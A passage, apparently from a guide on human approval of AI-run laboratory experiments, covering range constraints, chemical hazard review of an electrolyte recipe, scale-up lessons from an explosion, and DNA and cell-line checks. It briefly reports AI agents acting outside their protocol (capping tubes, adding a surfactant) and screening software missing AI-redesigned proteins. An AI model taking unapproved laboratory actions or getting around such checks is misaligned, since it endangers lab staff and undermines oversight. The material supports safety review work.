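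- c₄(x) = the number of materials in the well that are not on the approved list.

For a run at 55 degrees with 28 microlitres in the well, 0.4 parts of oxidant and only listed materials, the four rules give −5, −2, −0.1 and 0, so the run is inside the range. At 65 degrees, the first rule would give 5, putting the run outside the range, and the AI would have to request approval.

Writing the rules out makes the reviewer settle details that a sentence can leave open. For example, T is the temperature of the liquid, which can rise above the heater setting if the reaction gives off heat. Software that reviews the plan can check only the heater setting, so keeping T within its limit also requires a sensor or a good prediction during the run.

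Limits on a single run also don't cap the total for the campaign. Molecule.one's reactions were only 28.6 microlitres each, but 10,080 of them make almost 290 millilitres of mixed solvents, copper salts and oxidants. If all of it goes into one waste bottle, that bottle may be the most dangerous vessel in the laboratory. The range therefore needs a limit on the total, and somebody has to decide which wastes may go into the same bottle.

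### Two allowed values can be dangerous together

The four limits above would have allowed the mixture that worried Molecule.one's chemists if DMSO and the oxidants were both on the list, because the temperature, volume and oxidant dose could each have been well within bounds. The main risk in approving a range is that a reviewer who sets each limit separately also approves every combination of the permitted values, and may have considered only a few of them.

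The remedy is to write rules about combinations. If d is the volume of DMSO in the well, a fifth rule could be

c₅(x) = n × d

The amounts of DMSO and strong oxidant can't be negative, so their product is zero or less only when at least one of them is zero. The AI may therefore use either one, but never both in the same well. A well with 0.4 parts of oxidant and 10 microlitres of DMSO has a product of 4, so it is outside the range even though the other four rules permit it.

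Ginkgo's limit on total volume was also a rule about a combination, because GPT-5 could choose a permitted volume of every reagent and still overfill the well. Chemical incompatibilities are easier to overlook than an overfilled well. A list of 30 materials contains 435 possible pairs, which a chemist with a compatibility chart can check in a day or two. It also contains 4,060 groups of three, and some hazards need three ingredients. For example, copper salts speed up the breakdown of hydrogen peroxide, which releases heat and oxygen, and this is much more serious in a flammable solvent than in water.

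The speed of a step can also be part of a dangerous combination. In an example from *Safe-SDL*, an AI planned to add a catalyst to a reactor all at once. A simulation predicted a spike to 300 degrees, more than the reactor could handle, so the system rejected the command. The AI then proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, which kept the temperature within bounds. A limit on the amount of catalyst would have allowed both plans or blocked both. The reviewer needed a limit on the rate of addition, or a rule that linked the rate to the cooling.

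Reviewers can test a range by looking for the worst run it allows. If they would refuse that run, the range is too wide. The worst run often has everything at its maximum, with the highest temperature, the largest volume, the strongest oxidant and the fastest addition. Low values can also be dangerous. A small volume of solvent can boil dry, and too little water can leave a reaction without anything to absorb its heat. Ten quantities that each have an upper and a lower limit give 1,024 combinations of extremes. Software can generate all of these, but a chemist has to say what makes one dangerous.

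### Matching the approval to hazard, novelty and scale

Most laboratories will need all three kinds of approval, sometimes within one campaign. A simple way to choose among them is to rate the work's hazard, novelty and scale, then use the kind of approval that the strictest rating requires.

| | Approve a range | Approve each batch | Approve every run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | At worst a minor injury or a spill that is easy to clean up | Flammable, corrosive or toxic materials with well-known precautions | A possible explosion, runaway reaction, dangerous gas or serious infection |
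| Novelty | The laboratory has already run this procedure with these materials | Familiar materials in new combinations or conditions | A reaction, organism or machine operation that is new to the laboratory |
| Scale | Microlitres in each run, with a limit on the campaign's total | Up to a few millilitres in each run | More than ten times the largest amount the laboratory has handled in this procedure |

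Laboratories should not average the ratings, because a small, familiar experiment can still involve a pathogen. The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and each laboratory should adjust them to its own equipment. The novelty rating falls with experience, so a laboratory can approve the first few runs of a harmless new procedure one at a time and then approve a range of runs together.

Under this scheme, GPT-5's protein mixtures would qualify for range approval once the procedure had worked a few times, but a round with newly added reagents would need batch approval. Molecule.one's small reactions would also need batch approval because they combined oxidants and organic solvents in new ways. The chemists later repeated some of these reactions by hand, at three times the concentration and with about 560 times as much starting material. If a robot had done that work, a person should have approved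 every run, because a larger reaction has less surface area relative to its volume and loses heat more slowly.

Scale matters even more in bioprocessing, where the same organism may go from a flask to a tank of many thousands of litres. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026) expect fully autonomous cycles to suit small volumes, and recommend human oversight alongside automation as processes approach production scale. The setting can also justify a stricter rating. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) describes full autonomy as an unacceptable operational risk at shared national facilities, because failures there are costly and users' experiments vary so much. A cloud laboratory has a similar mix of users, so its operator has reason to be stricter than a laboratory where one team runs one project.

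*Safe-SDL* proposes giving systems more freedom as they gain experience, typically after hundreds of operations without an incident, and withdrawing it automatically after a safety incident. Automatic withdrawal is sound. A clean record is a good reason to relax the review of minor hazards, but a poor one for hazards that are rare and severe. After 300 runs without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1% per run at the usual 95% confidence level, which might be acceptable for a spilled buffer but not for a fire. The record also covers only the range of conditions the AI has used so far, and an AI that is searching for better results will tend to move outside it.

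### Unlisted actions, unexpected results and amendments

Even when people write a range carefully, the AI will sometimes propose something they did not consider. Le Cong, a Stanford University researcher who co-founded the laboratory AI project LabOS, told GEN, a biotechnology magazine, that he recommends adding this sentence to the AI's instructions: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." This is the right default because people cannot list everything that could go wrong. It would have applied when one AutoDNA agent decided to cap the tubes and when others added a surfactant to the DNA synthesis.

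The rule works only if the protocol gives amounts, rates and conditions as well as actions, because "add hydrogen peroxide" alone could cover a drop or a litre. The rule is also only an instruction to a language model, which may overlook it or misjudge whether the protocol states an action. Cong himself warns that AI systems sometimes exceed their parameters, so separate software should enforce the rule.

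Cong's rule and the constraints deal with what the AI does, but an approved action can still have an unexpected result. For bioprocess laboratories, Helleckes and colleagues propose three safeguards. The laboratory should define when the system may act and when it may only make suggestions. A person should have to step in whenever measurements fall outside the expected range. The system should also log what it measured, proposed and did. The second safeguard can catch problems that a list of permitted inputs misses. A culture that suddenly uses twice as much oxygen may have received only the approved nutrients, and the AI might treat the reading as an interesting result to follow up. The reviewer should therefore write down the expected measurements when approving the range, before anyone has seen a result they might try to explain away.

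In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent choose which samples to measure in a test of oxidants for making a dye. People had designed the reactions and prepared the plate. Before the agent could start, a researcher approved the objective, the measurement method, the volume and number of injections, and the wells it could use. The agent then worked within those limits without further approval, once for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher. The approval let the researcher leave, but it covered only measurements of samples that already existed. Liu and colleagues note that their checks do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

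About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to measure every well, which meant raising the limit from 20 injections to 30. The software had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new number was entered directly in the campaign's record, without approval. Ten more injections of a prepared sample are harmless, but the same shortcut could have been used to raise a temperature. A laboratory that approves ranges needs a quick way to amend them that shows the reviewer the old limit, the new limit and the reason for the change. The reviewer should then check the new limit together with all the others, because raising one value can make another dangerous.

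## Reviewing the plan and its chemical hazards

Whether an approval covers one run or a thousand, the reviewer should read the plan before the code, because judging whether a command is safe requires knowing what the materials will do. The chemical review starts with a list of every substance, along with its safety data sheet. The reviewer then checks for substances that must not be mixed, calculates the amounts involved and the heat and gas they could produce, and decides where everything will go before and after the run.

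*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that turn a chemist's request into instructions for a liquid handler at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. One of the five test requests is for 24 electrolytes, the solutions that carry charge inside a battery. Each vial holds 500 microlitres of propylene carbonate, an organic solvent, with one of three lithium salts and up to 1% ethylene carbonate, a compound related to the solvent. The robot then stirs the vials at 40 degrees for 30 minutes.

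Panapitiya and colleagues scored the agents on how closely their steps and amounts matched an expert's version. Neither score measures hazard. The system relies on a person to verify the steps before the machine runs them.

### Listing every substance

The reviewer needs the name, concentration and amount of everything in the plan, both for each vial and for the whole run. The request gives only the amounts for each vial, so the reviewer has to add up the totals.

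| Substance | Vials | Amount in each vial | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lithium perchlorate | 6 | 20 mg | 120 mg |
| Lithium tetrafluoroborate | 6 | 20 mg | 120 mg |
| Lithium hexafluorophosphate | 12 | 20 mg in six, 50 mg in six | 420 mg |
| Propylene carbonate with 0 to 1% ethylene carbonate | 24 | 500 µL | 12 mL |

The table is correct but omits hydrogen fluoride, the most dangerous substance in the run. Hydrogen fluoride is toxic and corrosive, and it forms when hexafluorophosphate reacts with water, which can come from ordinary air. Nobody orders it for this experiment, so it will not appear on a list compiled from the stockroom. The reviewer should therefore add the expected products, likely by-products, water in the air, washing liquids and waste to the table.

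The list should also include the bottles the robot draws from. A 25-gram bottle of hexafluorophosphate holds about 60 times what the run uses, and a dropped bottle or a loose lid exposes all of it.

### Reading the safety data sheets

A safety data sheet is a supplier's account of the hazards of one product. Of its 16 numbered sections, a reviewer mostly needs 2 (hazards), 7 (handling and storage), 10 (reactivity) and 13 (disposal). The reviewer should use the current sheet for the product in the bottle, because suppliers can rate the same chemical differently. Fisher Scientific's *Safety Data Sheet* (2010), revised in 2021, puts lithium perchlorate in the most severe category of oxidising solids and warns of severe skin burns. American Elements' *Lithium Perchlorate* puts it one category lower and warns only of skin irritation. Unless the supplier can explain the difference, the reviewer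 should plan for the more severe rating.

The layout of a safety data sheet can also hide a hazard. Fisher Scientific's *Material Safety Data Sheet* for hexafluorophosphate lists strong oxidising agents and strong acids as incompatible materials, but not water. It lists moist air and water under "conditions to avoid", and hydrogen fluoride among the decomposition products. Software that copied only the incompatible materials into a plan, or a reviewer in a hurry, would miss the salt's main danger.

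A reviewer can't tell from one product's safety data sheet whether a mixture is safe. Fisher Scientific warns that the information in its sheets may not hold when a material is used in combination with others or in any process. Every experimental plan is a process, and nearly all plans combine materials, so the reviewer also has to consider the hazards of each pair of materials.

### Incompatible pairs and the order of addition

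Reviewers can check pairs of substances by listing them along the top and side of a grid and marking each square as safe, dangerous or unknown. The grid should include water, the vials and anything that might share a waste bottle. Unknown squares need either a small test or an answer from someone who has worked with both substances.

The recipe deliberately dissolves lithium perchlorate, an oxidiser that can supply oxygen to a fire, in propylene carbonate, which can burn. The solution could therefore burn in a sealed vial, even inside an argon-filled enclosure. Following the sheet's advice to keep perchlorate away from organic material would rule out six of the 24 vials.

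Battery researchers use this mixture anyway. *The Influence of Carbonaceous Matrices and Electrocatalytic MnO2 Nanopowders* describes cells filled with a solution more than twice as concentrated as the recipe's. The researchers built the cells in an argon glove box, and they remark that lithium perchlorate has no industrial use because of severe safety issues. The reviewer should first ask whether the experiment needs perchlorate. If it does, it is reasonable to approve a dilute solution at 40 degrees, provided that nothing heats it much further or dries it out.

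*Investigations on the dissolution behavior of silicon in aqueous HF-HClO4-mixtures* reports that perchlorates usually react slowly at first, but that heat, mechanical action and static electricity have all set off explosive decompositions. The robot's powder dispenser is therefore worth checking, because it rubs dry powder against a moving part and may still contain traces of an organic powder from an earlier job. *An aqueous electrolyte of the widest potential window* reports that nothing happened when sodium perchlorate was heated with electrode materials to 200 degrees, but this is weak evidence here because the test used a different salt and did not include the solvent.

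Perchlorate and hexafluorophosphate are a less obvious pair to check. Perchlorate is a strong oxidiser, and the safety data sheet for hexafluorophosphate carries a warning against those. The two never share a vial, but they share a plate, perhaps a dispenser and quite possibly a waste bottle. A reviewer who checks only the contents of each vial will miss the pair.

The order of addition can determine whether a permitted pair is safe. Chemists add concentrated acid to water, rather than water to acid, so that plenty of water is always there to absorb the heat. In the electrolyte recipe, the order affects how long hexafluorophosphate powder sits in open vials. The expert's version sensibly adds it after the other two salts, then adds the liquids and caps the vials. But if the dispenser takes a minute per vial, the first portion still sits in its open vial for at least 12 minutes before the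 solvent is added. The reviewer therefore needs to see the times as well as the order.

The plan needs a separate line for capping because the request does not mention it. Panapitiya and colleagues report that the agents repeatedly left out steps, including capping. Some of their models also treated the 1% ethylene carbonate solution as the pure compound, an error to check for when reviewing the code.

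### Amounts, heat and gas

Once the dangerous pairs are known, the reviewer can estimate how much harm each could do. For heat, the quickest estimate is the temperature rise if none of the heat escapes:

ΔT = Q / (m × c)

The temperature rise is Q/(mc), where Q is the heat released in joules, m is the mass of the liquid in grams, and c is the heat in joules needed to warm one gram by one degree. The 20 mg of perchlorate in one vial can supply at most 12 mg of oxygen. Burning an organic liquid releases about 13 joules for each milligram of oxygen, so Q is about 160 joules. The vial holds 0.6 grams of liquid with a c of roughly 1.7, which gives a rise of nearly 160 degrees.

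That would heat the liquid from 40 degrees to about 200, and the carbon dioxide and steam would probably blow off the cap or break the vial. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that all the oxygen reacts at once and that the glass absorbs no heat. Even then, the six vials together would release only about 1,000 joules, enough to warm a mug of water by one degree. This could send glass flying and ruin the plate, but a serious fire would be unlikely unless something flammable was nearby.

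Hydrogen fluoride is the larger concern. *The Role of Sub- and Supercritical CO2 as “Processing Solvent”* sets out the reactions. Hexafluorophosphate first splits into lithium fluoride and phosphorus pentafluoride, which then reacts with water:

LiPF₆ ⇌ LiF + PF₅

PF₅ + H₂O → 2 HF + POF₃

Three further reactions with water each release one more molecule of hydrogen fluoride, so one unit of the salt can produce five in total. The salt has a molar mass of 151.91 grams per mole, so 420 mg is 2.76 millimoles. That amount can produce five times as many moles of hydrogen fluoride, which weigh 277 mg at 20 grams per mole. The first reaction with water alone would produce 111 mg. Tetrafluoroborate also contains fluorine, and complete breakdown of its 120 mg could add about 77 mg. Reviewers may well overlook this source because hexafluorophosphate is better known as a hazard.

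Producing the full 277 mg of hydrogen fluoride would require about 200 mg of water, or four drops. A run under dry conditions contains far less water, which limits how much hydrogen fluoride can form. The table assumes 4-millilitre vials, and its last column assumes that all the hydrogen fluoride escapes into one cubic metre of air, about the size of a robot's enclosure.

| Source of water | Water | Most hydrogen fluoride | Concentration in 1 m³ of air |
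| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solvent with 13 parts per million of water | 0.09 mg | 0.2 mg | 0.25 ppm |
| Humid room air sealed into the 12 vials | 0.5 mg | 1 mg | 1.3 ppm |
| Solvent with 1,000 parts per million of water | 7 mg | 16 mg | 20 ppm |
| Four drops of water from a leak or a rinse | 200 mg | 277 mg | 340 ppm |

The US workplace limit for hydrogen fluoride is 3 ppm averaged over eight hours, and the federal research agency NIOSH rates 30 ppm as immediately dangerous to life or health. The concentration is below both figures in the dry cases but more than ten times the NIOSH figure in the wettest one.

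Much less would reach the air in practice. Some hydrogen fluoride stays dissolved in the solvent, and some attacks the glass. *Two electrolyte decomposition pathways at nickel-rich cathode surfaces in lithium-ion batteries* reports such an attack on the glass fibre in battery cells. The salt also breaks down slowly, according to *Facilitating uniform lithium-ion transport via polymer-assisted formation of unique interfaces*. Half an hour at 40 degrees would therefore use up only part of it, even in a wet vial.

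*Redefining LiF as a Nanostructured Building Block for Interphase Engineering* explains that heat speeds up the reaction, so a missing cooling step would remove some of that protection. The request does not tell the robot to cool the plate after heating. Panapitiya and colleagues found that their agents left out a required return to 25 degrees about half the time, unless the request stated it explicitly. If that happened here, a plate meant to be held at 40 degrees for 30 minutes could stay at that temperature all weekend.

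### Storage and disposal

The reviewer needs to know where each material is stored before the run, which bottle receives each waste, what that bottle already contains and who will empty it. Fisher Scientific recommends storing lithium perchlorate in a cool, dry place under an inert gas, away from combustible materials. It therefore should not share a shelf with propylene carbonate, a combustible solvent, even though an electrolyte project might naturally keep them together.

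Waste is easier to get wrong because it can mix chemicals from experiments that different people reviewed. The other test requests for AutoLabs involve methanol, aqueous ammonia, and sulfuric acid in water. A laboratory could approve each experiment separately and let the robot empty all the waste into one bottle. The water would then react with the hexafluorophosphate and release hydrogen fluoride.

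The methanol would also mix with the perchlorate. According to CAMEO Chemicals' *Chemical Datasheet*, from a US government database, boiling barium perchlorate with alcohols produces highly explosive compounds. Conditions in a waste bottle at room temperature are much milder, and the mixture would probably not react. Somebody who later distilled it to recover the solvent would be in more danger, and might not know that it contained perchlorate, because an accurate label such as "organic solvents" would not mention it.

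### Conditions for approving the electrolyte recipe

A reviewer could reasonably approve this recipe, but not as the request stands, since it does not mention the atmosphere, the caps, the cooling or the waste. The reviewer should require the following changes:

- The laboratory measures the water in the solvent by Karl Fischer titration, a chemical test for traces of water, and rejects it above a set limit such as 50 parts per million.
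- A person or the robot handles the hexafluorophosphate under dry gas, from opening the bottle to capping the last vial.
- The vials are made of a plastic that resists both hydrogen fluoride and the solvent.
- The plan includes capping before heating and a return to 25 degrees after 30 minutes, and a separate cut-off stops the heater if it gets too hot.
- The enclosure has an exhaust that carries gas out of the room, and it keeps running after the heating ends.
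- Each salt has its own dry, labelled waste container, and nobody rinses the hexafluorophosphate vials with water on the robot's deck.
- The person who unloads the plate has suitable gloves, calcium gluconate gel and training in treating hydrogen fluoride burns.

The water limit is practical, since *The Impact of Li Grain Size on Coulombic Efficiency in Li Batteries* reports 13 parts per million of water in its propylene carbonate and 10 in the finished solution. Testing a reagent's water content is better than trusting the label. *Heats of Formation of Lithium Perchlorate, Ammonium Perchlorate, and Sodium Perchlorate* reports that lithium perchlorate with a stated water content of 0.1% actually contained about 1.84%, apparently because moist air had got in.

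The gel and the training matter because a burn may not hurt at first. Chem-Impex warns on its sheet for the related potassium salt that symptoms can take up to 24 hours to appear, while fluoride continues to damage the tissue under the skin.

The reviewer should approve the first runs one at a time because they could release a dangerous gas. Once a few runs with measured water contents have gone well, the reviewer could reasonably approve later ones in batches. The recipe should go back to the reviewer if it changes to a different solvent, a hotter plate or a larger vial.

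### The Texas Tech explosion and the check on scale

A plan that passes all these checks at one scale can be dangerous at another. In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers, burned his hands and face and injured an eye when the compound he was stirring detonated. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes the events in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*.

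The student and a first-year colleague were making a derivative of nickel hydrazine perchlorate. This is much more dangerous than lithium perchlorate because the same compound contains both the fuel and the oxidiser. The professors in charge had set a limit of 100 mg, but they told only some of the students, and only by word of mouth. They assumed senior students would pass it on. None of the students CSB interviewed knew of a strict 100 mg limit. They believed they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 mg.

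The two students had been making batches of 50 to 300 mg. They needed more material for all their tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once. That is 100 times the professors' limit and at least 33 times any earlier batch. The 10 grams is the intended amount, since nobody weighed the product. The students did not consult the professors, and no written university rule required them to.

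Their precaution was based on small samples, which had not ignited or exploded on impact when wet with water or hexane. They assumed a larger amount would behave the same way. The student put about half the product into a mortar, added hexane and gently broke up the lumps with a pestle. He took off his goggles when he had finished, then went back to stir the compound once more without them, and it detonated.

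CSB found that nobody had formally evaluated whether water or hexane would control the hazard at that quantity. The laboratory had no written procedure for making the compound and no written limit on the amount. The university's safety plan required prior approval for some procedures, but only because of health hazards, so the requirement did not cover explosives. CSB recommended putting safety-critical information in writing and checking that recipients understand it.

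An earlier near miss should have prompted such a rule. About three years before the 2010 accident, a student in the same research groups confused the units and made 30 grams of an explosive compound. A professor learned of it at a group meeting and immediately divided the material into smaller portions. The student who was later injured saw this, but nobody reported it outside the groups. CSB concludes that written procedures on the danger of scaling up might have made the accident less likely.

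No AI was involved, but an AI planner could easily make the same choice for the same reasons. One large batch saves time and avoids the variation between small ones, which matters if the planner has been told to get consistent data. The word "small" in its instructions would be no more effective than it was with the students. The plan should state a maximum in milligrams, and the reviewer should compare each new amount with the largest the laboratory has handled safely.

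Explosive or highly toxic materials need an absolute limit on quantity as well as one relative to earlier batches. Going from 50 mg to 500 mg of an explosive compound is only a tenfold increase, but 500 mg can injure somebody. After the accident, a safety board for the research programme recommended a maximum of 500 mg, based on US Navy guidance that this much can cause injury, though not permanent injury. The Texas Tech professors considered this still too risky and set their own limit at 50 mg, half the limit they had previously given orally.

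Scale also affects reactions that are not explosive. If a reaction mixture's volume increases 100-fold and its shape stays the same, its surface area increases only about 22-fold, so each gram has less than a quarter as much surface through which to lose heat. A reaction that stays at 40 degrees in a vial may overheat in a flask. For any large increase in scale, the reviewer should ask for a new heat estimate or a measurement at an intermediate size.

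### How far small volumes protect

Tobias and Wahab are right that the small quantities in most autonomous laboratories limit the severity of most accidents. For example, even complete combustion of the perchlorate in the electrolyte recipe would release very little heat. The argument is weaker when one fault can affect many vessels rather than just one, or when a small amount is enough to hurt somebody.

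All 24 vials sit on one heated plate, so a stuck heater would overheat them together. The reviewer should therefore base the heat estimate on the whole plate. The instructions for AutoLabs's agents allow heating up to 180 degrees, so a temperature mistyped as 140 instead of 40 would pass that limit, even though 140 degrees is hot enough for propylene carbonate to give off vapour that can ignite.

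Pooling waste removes the protection more gradually. Fifty runs of the recipe would produce 600 millilitres of liquid containing 6 grams of perchlorate and 21 grams of hexafluorophosphate. With enough water, the hexafluorophosphate could release almost 14 grams of hydrogen fluoride.

The size and ventilation of the room matter as much as the volume of liquid when a gas is toxic. The 277 mg from the wettest case would give about 7 ppm in a closed room of 50 cubic metres, compared with 340 ppm inside the robot's enclosure. Anyone who opened the enclosure to see what had gone wrong would breathe the higher concentration. The alarm should therefore include an instruction to keep the door shut until the exhaust has cleared the gas.

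## Confirming the identity of biological materials

Small volumes give much less protection when the material is alive. Tobias and Wahab point out that organisms copy themselves, so the size of a spill does not limit the eventual harm. A single bacterium that divides every 30 minutes has about a million descendants after ten hours if it has enough food. The GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo did not have this problem because it used a cell-free mixture, which cannot multiply, but other autonomous laboratories grow bacteria, yeast or human cells.

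Identity is also harder to establish for biological materials than for chemicals. Lithium perchlorate may absorb water, but it does not turn into a different salt. A culture can mutate or be overtaken by a faster-growing one without looking any different. The reviewer therefore has to check the sequence in the file, the material in the tube and the laboratory's clearance separately.

| Question | Main checks | What a pass leaves open |
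| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the sequence in the file the intended one? | Comparison with a map and with databases, screening for dangerous sequences | The tube may hold something else |
| Is the material in the tube the one in the file? | Barcodes, sequencing, DNA profiles of cell lines | The material may need more containment than the room has |
| Is the laboratory cleared to handle it? | Risk group, containment level, approvals and permits | The robot may spread material in a way that nobody assessed |

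### Comparing the file with its map

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and biologists use plasmids to give bacteria new genes. An annotated plasmid map shows where each gene and control region begins and ends. Software aligns the sequence in the plan with the map's sequence and lists the differences. Two files of the same plasmid can start at different points on the ring. The software then has to rotate one sequence to match the other's starting point before comparing them, or it will report thousands of differences that don't exist.

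The reviewer then needs to know which differences matter. Addgene's *Plasmids 101* describes a sensible routine for this. Staff at Addgene, a non-profit repository that distributes plasmids to laboratories, look for changed bases, missing pieces and insertions that could stop the plasmid working. They check whether a mutation alters the protein, and they confirm that the gene comes from the stated species. If something doesn't fit, they ask the laboratory that deposited the plasmid.

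Searching public databases for the sequence provides a check that doesn't depend on the map. If the plan names a jellyfish protein but the closest known sequence comes from a bacterium, somebody has probably attached the wrong file. An AI planner should also retrieve sequences directly from a database record instead of writing them out, because a language model can drop or change a base when it reproduces a sequence thousands of bases long.

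When a plasmid doesn't match its map, the map is sometimes wrong. *New and Redesigned pRS Plasmid Shuttle Vectors for Genetic Manipulation* reports several errors in the public sequences of common yeast plasmids. The published sequences of three of them omitted a 163-base insertion that sharply reduced the yield of a standard copying reaction. The errors probably went unnoticed because people had assembled the maps from the published sequences of the parts. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, and the reviewer shouldn't assume that the map is correct.

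### Screening for sequences of concern

A sequence of concern is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Many companies that make custom DNA check orders for these sequences before filling them. The reviewer should ask for the result of this check, because it comes from people who have no stake in the experiment.

US rules on nucleic acid synthesis screening have been unsettled since 2025. A framework from April 2024 made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace that framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from the federal health agency ASPR. The replacement, NSTM-6, came out on 5 November 2026.

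The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, summarises the new policy in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science money must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the federal standards agency NIST has verified;
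- verify their customers and report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under verified conditions. Violations can lead to immediate loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility for more, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

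The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories. Until a supplier is certified, the reviewer should ask it in writing what it screens. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier.

United Kingdom guidance, in place since October 2024, tells suppliers to verify the customer's identity for every order, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. For sequences from some regulated organisms, it also tells them to get proof that the customer may legally have them. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that British ministers are considering a law. The EU's Biotech Act would add biosecurity safeguards, but it was still a proposal in mid-2026, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. An international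 standard, ISO 20688-2:2024, sets out how to screen orders, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* notes that no country has to adopt it. A laboratory can still write the standard into its contracts.

An autonomous laboratory that makes its own DNA, as AutoDNA does, has no outside supplier to screen the sequences. Its reviewer should require every sequence to be screened before synthesis, including those the AI writes during a campaign. Cost is a poor reason to skip screening, since *Closing the implementation gap* points to free, open-source screening software from IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation.

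Screening is weakest on newly designed sequences, because the software mostly compares an order with sequences it already has. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes a study published in Science in October 2025, in which screening software missed some protein sequences that AI had redesigned. The tests took place entirely on computers, and nobody showed that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies issued fixes before the study was published.

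Judging a sequence by its function would help, but it is much harder than comparing the sequence with a list. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a US standard that was to require judging sequences by function from 13 October 2026. Eleven days before that date, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. The November policy makes NIST responsible for maintaining both the list and the algorithm that identifies sequences of concern.

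A "no match" result means only that the software did not recognise the sequence. This would be odd for a well-known natural gene, and the reviewer should ask why it happened. It is expected for a designed protein, so the reviewer needs other evidence, such as which natural protein the design started from and what the changes are meant to do. A plan should not run if nobody can answer those questions.

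### Checking what is in the tube

A barcode on a tube links it to a record in the laboratory's database. If the robot scans every tube before opening it and compares the code with the plan, it will catch a tube in the wrong position, but not one that somebody filled from the wrong flask. Only a test of the contents can reveal that mistake, and the best test for a plasmid is to sequence all of it.

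Errors are common enough to justify the test. *Measuring the burden of hundreds of BioBricks defines an evolutionary limit* compared 215 plasmids carrying BioBricks, which are standard DNA parts from a public registry, with the registry's sequences. It found that 185 (86%) matched exactly, 23 had fairly minor discrepancies, and 7 had major ones such as large deletions. The researchers had also initially mislabeled 11 plasmids (about 5%) in their own records, listing eight under the wrong part and three under the wrong backbone, the section that carries the part.

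At the same rates, a plan that used 20 such plasmids would have a 95% chance of including at least one that differed from its record and a nearly 50% chance of including at least one with a major discrepancy. Plasmids from a careful supplier should have fewer discrepancies. Most of the minor discrepancies were single-base changes or deletions that may have had no effect.

The researchers could not always tell whether a discrepancy was an old error in the registry or a later mutation. Such mutations matter in a long campaign because a bacterium that has lost a burdensome gene grows faster than its neighbours, and its descendants can take over the culture. After several weeks, the culture may no longer match its recorded sequence. The reviewer should require a second sequencing during any campaign that keeps a culture growing for weeks, and another if the measurements suddenly change.

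Error rates from different studies can also measure different things. *Quantifying DNA point mutations in commercially available AAV reporter vectors and plasmids* found mutations in a green fluorescent protein gene in 2 of 152 sequences (1.3%) from commercial plasmids and 48 of 542 (8.9%) from commercial AAV, a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Each sequence came from a single DNA molecule, so a tube with a few mutated copies still held mostly the right gene. In a sample of a BioBrick plasmid with a large deletion, by contrast, all or nearly all the copies were wrong.

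Some experiments mix hundreds of plasmids in one tube, and nobody can remove the faulty ones. *Highly replicated experiments studying complex genotypes using nested DNA barcodes* put a short identifying sequence, or barcode, into each plasmid, then sequenced the barcodes along with the neighbouring genes. Between 68% and 99% of the genes in each library were perfectly correct, and the paper left the barcodes of the faulty plasmids out of its analysis. This protects the results, but the faulty plasmids stay in the tube, so a reviewer worried about what one of them might do should reject the whole mixture.

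### Authenticating cell lines

A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories keep growing, often for decades. Laboratories can tell one human line from another without sequencing the whole genome by comparing short tandem repeats (STRs), which are places in the DNA where a short sequence occurs several times in a row. The number of repeats at each place varies from person to person, so the counts at a dozen or more places make a profile that identifies the donor.

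One common formula for comparing a sample with a reference profile is

match = 2 × shared / (sample + reference)

Here "sample" and "reference" are the numbers of different repeat counts in each profile, and "shared" is the number they have in common. *Cell line authentication* (Ralston and Haskayne, 2026) describes a sample that a customer submitted as CHP-212, a nerve-tumour line. The reference had 27 counts and the sample had 38, including all 27 from the reference. The match was 54/65, or 83%, which was high enough to class the sample as related to CHP-212. But the sample also had 11 counts that the reference lacked, and further analysis showed that a second line, NCI-H1299, had contaminated it. Software that checked only whether the match exceeded 80% would have passed the sample.

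In 2024 and 2025, customers sent 1,328 established human cell lines for authentication to NorthGene, a British company that sells these tests. NorthGene found that 4.7% of the lines were misidentified in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. Another 1.8% in 2024 and 1.6% in 2025 were contaminated with a different human line.

Older studies found much higher rates. *A Combination of Species Identification and STR Profiling Identifies Cross-contaminated Cells* tested 482 human tumour lines and authenticated only 79.5%. Most of the others had the wrong profile, but 4.4% of all lines tested came from the wrong species and 1.7% were mixtures. A laboratory in China found that about 25% of 380 lines were misidentified or contaminated between 2009 and 2013, according to *Investigation of Cross-Contamination and Misidentification of 278 Widely Used Tumor Cell Lines*.

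The fall may be partly real, since journals and funders now ask for authentication, but the samples are not comparable. Ralston and Haskayne point out that NorthGene's customers are mostly in western Europe and that many test their cells routinely, which would lower the rate. Some may send cells only when they suspect a problem, which would raise it. A laboratory that has never tested its cells has no good reason to assume its rate is 2.4%.

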